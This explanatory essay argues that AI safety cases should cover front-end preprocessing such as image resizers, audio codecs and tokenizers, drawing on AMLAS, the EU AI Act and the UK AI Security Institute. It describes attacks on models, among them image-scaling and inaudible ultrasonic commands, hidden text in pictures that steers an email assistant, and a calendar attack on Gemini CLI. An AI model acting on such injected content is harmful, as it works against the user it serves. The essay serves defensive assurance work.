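Saving the token numbers a model received, or recording which image library prepared a picture, takes a developer little effort, but a busy team can easily skip it. A safety case gives the team a reason to keep these records. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and makers of cars, aircraft and medical software have since taken it up.

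### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument connecting them, according to Buhl, Hilton and colleagues in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* Of these, people most often leave out the argument.

The maker of a voice assistant might claim that it will not unlock the front door on a command that nobody in the room can hear, and cite the tests in which LipRead caught about 99 per cent of unmanipulated ultrasonic commands. To establish the claim, the maker also has to argue that the detector finishes before the door unlocks, that customers' microphones behave like the tested ones, that attackers won't disguise their commands, and that missing about one attack in a hundred is tolerable for a front door. Each step needs evidence or an open statement that it is an assumption. Engineers often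 draw such an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

Feakins and colleagues found a missing step in the argument of a published framework for AI. The framework bases the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough.

A careful safety case also records reasons to doubt it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) calls these reasons argument defeaters and provides templates for them. In the door example, one defeater is Ning and colleagues' finding that LipRead's measures classed an ultrasonic command as genuine on three recent phones. The 99 per cent figure may still be right for the microphones in the original tests, but it is not enough to show that LipRead will work on a customer's phone.

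### Guidance on machine-learning components

Under the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), developers should describe how the machine-learning component connects to the system's sensors. The makers of a cancer-screening tool, for example, have to define which types and configurations of X-ray machine may supply its images, because performance can differ between them. When engineers install the model, they must consider wrong inputs that come from noise, a complicated environment or an adversary, and record them in a log.

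Hawkins and colleagues give preprocessing much less attention, treating it as a way to prepare training data by adding labels, rescaling values, removing noise or filling gaps. They don't mention resizers, codecs or tokenizers, which is unsurprising in a February 2021 document focused on models trained with labelled examples, mainly classifiers.

These components would fit under one of the guidance's standard claims, that the test platform sufficiently represents the platform on which the model will run. A team that tests a classifier with Pillow's widening kernel and ships it with OpenCV's fixed one would fail to meet that claim. But Hawkins and colleagues do not develop the claim, so the team gets no advice on what evidence to collect.

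The guidance from Hawkins and colleagues may also miss some software updates. Developers must repeat the deployment stage whenever they update the machine-learning component, which the guidance defines as the model together with the hardware and software it runs on. An image library on the same computer probably falls under this definition, but a resizer in a separate phone app may not. The guidance also requires developers to monitor important assumptions during operation, which would cover the phone app if someone had recorded its resizer as an assumption.

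AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so Hawkins and colleagues tell readers to combine it with other documents, such as ISO/PAS 21448 (now ISO 21448), on the safety of road vehicles' intended functionality, and UL 4600, on autonomous products. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, came later. A car maker using several of these has to decide which one governs the camera's image processing. Otherwise, each team may assume that another has covered it.

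York has also published broader methods. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, its SACE guidance sits above AMLAS and covers the whole system in its environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Paterson, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) extends the whole-system approach to general-purpose AI. Bloomfield and colleagues' templates use a sensor as their example of a component with machine learning, and include a template for systems that change over time. A front end fits naturally into all three approaches.

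### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, such as those companies use in recruitment. Several of its provisions apply indirectly to the front end, although the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page does not contain the words "sensor" or "preprocessing".

High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so a provider can't ignore an update that changes what the model receives. These systems must also be as resilient as possible to internal faults and inconsistencies, which could include a resizer that erases small print. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but a figure measured with one resizer may be wrong for a customer who uses another.

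The provisions on attacks are less clear. Article 15 lists adversarial examples, defined as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. A provider could argue that an image-scaling attack falls outside this definition, because the resizer changes the picture and the model may make no mistake. The attack would still fall under the more general duty to resist outsiders who exploit "system vulnerabilities" to change a system's outputs. The Act's preamble supports the broader reading. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*, a law firm's copy of the relevant passage, includes a system's other digital assets and underlying computing infrastructure among the possible targets, as well as trained models.

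Legal and technical experts differ on how closely a provider has to examine each part of a system. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, wrote in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), before the Act became law, that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the system as a whole and not directly to its internal components. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) list sensors and preprocessing among a system's components and argue that each component needs its own assessment. The difference is smaller in practice, because the Joint Research Centre also calls for a risk assessment based on the system's design, which requires knowing what the components are. But under the Centre's reading, a provider can compensate for a weak resizer with a safeguard elsewhere, such as a confirmation step.

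None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. An amending regulation published in July 2026 moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns products already subject to EU safety law. Many ordinary assistants will fall under neither annex, so their developers will have to decide for themselves whether to write a safety case.

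### Safety cases for frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute has promoted safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Safety cases at AISI* describes the institute's programme, which concentrates on loss of control and highly autonomous AI. Neither that page nor Buhl and colleagues' article for the institute covers sensors or preprocessing, but both are short introductions, so the omission is weak evidence of what the institute would expect in a complete case. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

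The institute's advice on evidence applies well to front ends. It says safety cases should include negative evidence, such as the failure of a capable and motivated red team (people who attack a system to test it) to break the safeguards. But it adds that a failed attack is weak evidence without reasons to trust the team's search for weaknesses. If a system also accepts photographs and voice notes, a red team that only types text has not tested those inputs.

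According to the institute, Anthropic included "affirmative cases" in an early sketch of its policies for highly capable models, and Google DeepMind planned a "safety case with red team validation" at one level of protection. These short descriptions don't define the boundaries of the system.

Feakins and colleagues object that most published work on frontier safety cases starts too late. The usual argument is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, argue from decisions made throughout an engine's design, and a test flight is only one part of the evidence. Habli also co-wrote AMLAS, so the objection is partly a defence of York's own methods, but it applies well to tokenizers. Developers who start a safety case at release can report which glitch tokens the model has, but it is too late to prevent them easily.

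### Reasons to include the front end

People who rely on a safety case want to know whether the product is safe, and nobody uses a model without its front end. If a hospital's scanner software shrinks an X-ray until a fracture disappears, it doesn't help the patient that the model would have recognised the fracture at full size.

Results measured at the model's input also may not hold for the files that people send. Suppose a test shows that a classifier keeps its answer as long as its input changes by no more than 10 brightness levels. The tester measures the change as a root mean square, a kind of average that gives large changes extra weight. If software produces the input by nearest-neighbour scaling at ratio β, it copies only one pixel in every β². An attacker who changes just those pixels by a levels changes the file by

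√(a²/β²) = a/β

but changes the model's input by the full a. At a ratio of 4, the attacker uses up the margin of 10 levels with a change of only 2.5 levels to the file. At a ratio of 8, 1.25 levels are enough. With area scaling at these ratios, the input never changes by more than the file does on this measure, so the whole margin carries over. The same model with the same test result can therefore tolerate four or eight times as much change to the file, depending only on the resizer.

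Whether the margin carries over also depends on how the change is measured. If the test had limited the largest change to any single pixel, the margin would carry over for both methods, because neither copying nor averaging can turn a change of 10 levels into a larger one. A safety case therefore has to state which measure it uses and where in the system that measure applies. Hawkins and colleagues similarly point out that a formal proof that a network tolerates pixel changes of less than 0.06 gives its user little information about how the network will cope with rain.

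For sound, one of the two margins sometimes cannot be converted into the other, because an ultrasonic command makes no audible difference to people in the room. A robustness test that adds noise to recordings would miss this attack, since the model transcribes the injected sentence correctly. Compression isn't a reliable safeguard either, since CodecAttack's perturbations often survived it.

Testing a model without its front end may also exaggerate what an outsider can do to the full system. *Preprocessors Matter!* reported that preprocessing hampers some query-based attacks.

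Changes to resizing software can also affect security. When Pillow's default scaling method changed in 2020, programs that didn't specify a method began to produce different images from the same files. That change improved security, but a team that moves its resizing from Pillow to OpenCV to save time may weaken it. Neither change alters the model's weights, so a safety case that tracks only the model's version would miss both.

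In January 2026, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues made a similar argument about text in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*. Developers often reuse an existing tokenizer without checking whether it suits the new model's languages and uses. Faults in the vocabulary then become permanent and spread through training into the finished product, and undocumented preprocessing can change a model's behaviour without anyone noticing. Alqahtani and colleagues call tokenizer design "a governance decision, not incidental plumbing", meaning that somebody should make the decision deliberately, record the reasons and take responsibility for it.

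They ask developers to include tokenizers in adversarial testing, handle special tokens carefully, audit the vocabulary, track versions, and archive each tokenizer with its known limitations. Much of the auditing requires no retraining. A developer can count tokens per character in each language and search an existing vocabulary for fragments of web code or entries that rarely appeared in the model's training data.

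Alqahtani and colleagues discuss the objection that models perform about equally well with different tokenizers. They reply that more than 90 per cent of common words are single tokens in the tokenizers under comparison, so these tokenizers split most ordinary benchmark text in much the same way. This limitation of benchmarks matters even more for safety than for average performance, because attackers can choose rare strings. Another objection is that models working directly on bytes will make tokenizer design obsolete. Alqahtani and colleagues answer that such models have to discover the structure of language by themselves, which takes more computation. A byte-level model would also still receive the invisible and look-alike characters that a reader can't detect.

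Their paper argues for a position and reports no experiments. Most of the research it cites concerns cost, performance and fairness between languages, and its few sentences on security don't estimate how many attacks an audit would prevent. *AdversariaLLM* provides better evidence for version control, because its corrections to tokenization and chat templates raised measured attack success on some models even though the models themselves hadn't changed. A safety case that cited the older measurements would have understated the risk.

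### Objections

A list of front-end components has no natural end. The software that opens the file comes before the resizer, the camera and its lens come before that, and the user's side includes the screen and the user's eyesight. Nobody could test every combination. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Adding three resizers and four file formats would raise the number to 202,272.

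The safety claim can determine which components the case must cover. If a developer claims that the model receives what the user saw, only components that act after the user's and model's versions separate can make the claim false. The developer can leave out the lens, which affects both versions equally, but must include the resizer, which changes only the model's version. For a voice assistant, the versions separate in the air of the room, so the case must also include the microphone. A developer can also reduce the number of combinations instead of testing them all. Converting every picture to one format and using one resizer brings the road-sign example back to 16,856.

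A second criticism is that a good safety case already assumes hostile input. If the system stays safe when an attacker controls everything the model receives, it doesn't matter how the attacker's input got there. This is correct where the safeguards work without examining the input, as when an assistant has no tool for sending money, but not where a person or a filter is supposed to catch bad input, because the front end may show them a different version from the one the model receives. A case that relies on a filter therefore needs evidence that the filter and the model process the same data.

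The most serious alternative is to limit what an agent may do. A rule that the assistant must ask before it emails a new address covers every route of attack, including those nobody has invented yet. The Joint Research Centre allows providers to reduce risks through measures outside the model, and Hawkins and colleagues say that a safeguard elsewhere in the system may reduce how much the developer has to prove about the machine-learning component. If money for safety work is short, a developer should spend it on these limits first.

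But limits on actions don't prevent wrong answers. An assistant that misreads a dose on a shrunken prescription label can harm the user without calling any tool. Asking a person to confirm an action works only if that person has accurate information, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that people tend to trust automated output too readily. The limits are also software settings that a default configuration can switch off, as in the calendar attack on Gemini CLI.

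Some engineers would also object that deliberate attacks belong to security, not safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the two fields have historically kept separate cases and that combining them is difficult. AMLAS sensibly includes a security requirement if it affects the safety of the system's output. An inaudible command that unlocks a door meets that test.

A longer safety case doesn't make a product safer, either. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already taken. They also criticise proposals to write separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because the stages affect one another. By the same reasoning, a separate safety case for the front end would be a mistake. The main case should cover the resizer, codec or tokenizer at the step that depends on it, preferably with an automated test run at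 every release.

### An assistant that reads pictures and sends email

Suppose a company sells an office assistant built on a hosted vision-language model. A user adds a picture, such as a photographed invoice, and asks the assistant to deal with it. The assistant can write and send email from the user's account. The company wants to claim that the assistant acts only on content its user could see.

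The claim needs to be more precise before anyone can test it. "Could see" might mean that an attentive person can read the text in the preview, on the smallest screen the app supports, before any email is sent. "Acts on" is harder to test because nobody can directly observe why a model wrote an email, but the company can run the same request many times with and without the hidden text and compare the emails. It can't use the 4 per cent figure from Zhao and colleagues' web agent, which had a different task and different tools.

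Four smaller claims could support the main one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The preview is the picture the model receives | The app shrinks each picture once, then displays and sends that same file. A test compares fingerprints of the two for every accepted format. | The hosting service may change the picture after it arrives. |
| People can read any text in the preview that the model can read | Volunteers and the model transcribe the same set of difficult pictures. | Users may not look as carefully as volunteers do. |
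| Nothing else reaches the model unseen | Engineers list everything in a request, including file names, quoted emails and tool descriptions, and compare the list with logs. | A user could scroll through a long email thread but probably won't. |
| No email leaves without approval | Testers try to send email without approval under every available setting. | Users may approve without reading. |

If the first three claims are true, unseen content never reaches the model, so the main claim holds however easily the model is manipulated. Approval belongs in the case because it limits the damage when one of the other claims fails. It doesn't guarantee the main claim, since hidden text could make the assistant put the wrong bank account number in a reply, and the user could read every word of that reply and still approve it.

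The volunteers' test shows how much evidence even a modest claim requires. If volunteers miss none of 300 pictures with faint text, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that they would miss fewer than 1 per cent of such pictures. With only 30 pictures, the limit would be about 10 per cent. Both figures hold only if the pictures are independent and resemble what attackers will send. Attackers will look for kinds of picture the company did not think of, so a red team should try to add new kinds to the test.

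The gap in the first row depends on the supplier, because the company can fingerprint the file it sends but not the data the hosting service gives the model. The company can keep pictures within the service's published size limits and, if the service offers the setting, have oversized ones rejected. Beyond that, the safety case relies on the supplier's documentation, and the company should record that reliance as an assumption.

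The main claim also leaves out an important hazard. If a blurred 7 on an invoice looks like a 1 after shrinking, the assistant may email the accounts department the wrong total. The claim still holds because the assistant acted only on content the user could see. The company needs a second claim, that the model receives the details the task depends on. A configuration audit can show whether a resizer can make different pictures identical, but the company would still have to test whether the model reads small digits correctly.

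A safety case written for one version of the assistant may not apply to the next. The table lists changes that would void part of the safety case.

| Change | What the company has to show again | How it might notice |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the app's image library | That people can read what the model reads, since both now get a different picture | Fingerprints of stored reference pictures change |
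| The service starts shrinking pictures that it used to leave alone | That the preview is the picture the model receives | The service rejects a reference picture or reports fewer tokens for it |
| A new model | That people can read what the model reads, because a better model may read fainter text | The supplier announces it |
| The assistant starts opening pictures in incoming mail by itself | Everything about previews, because nobody looks at them | A review of new features |
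| A new tool server with its own default settings | That no email leaves without approval | The approval tests fail |

The first row shows why it helps to display the file that the app sends. If a library update changes the picture the model receives, the preview changes with it, so they still match. If the app computed its preview separately, the same update could make the two differ without any visible sign.

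Token counts can reveal some changes on the supplier's side. Under Anthropic's published rules, a 1920 × 1080 screenshot takes 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens when a model receives it unchanged, and 52 × 30 = 1,560 after the reduction that standard models require. A daily test with one reference picture would expose a switch between these rules, but not a new scaling method that produces a picture of the same size. To learn of that kind of change, the company has to ask the supplier to announce changes in preprocessing as it announces new models.
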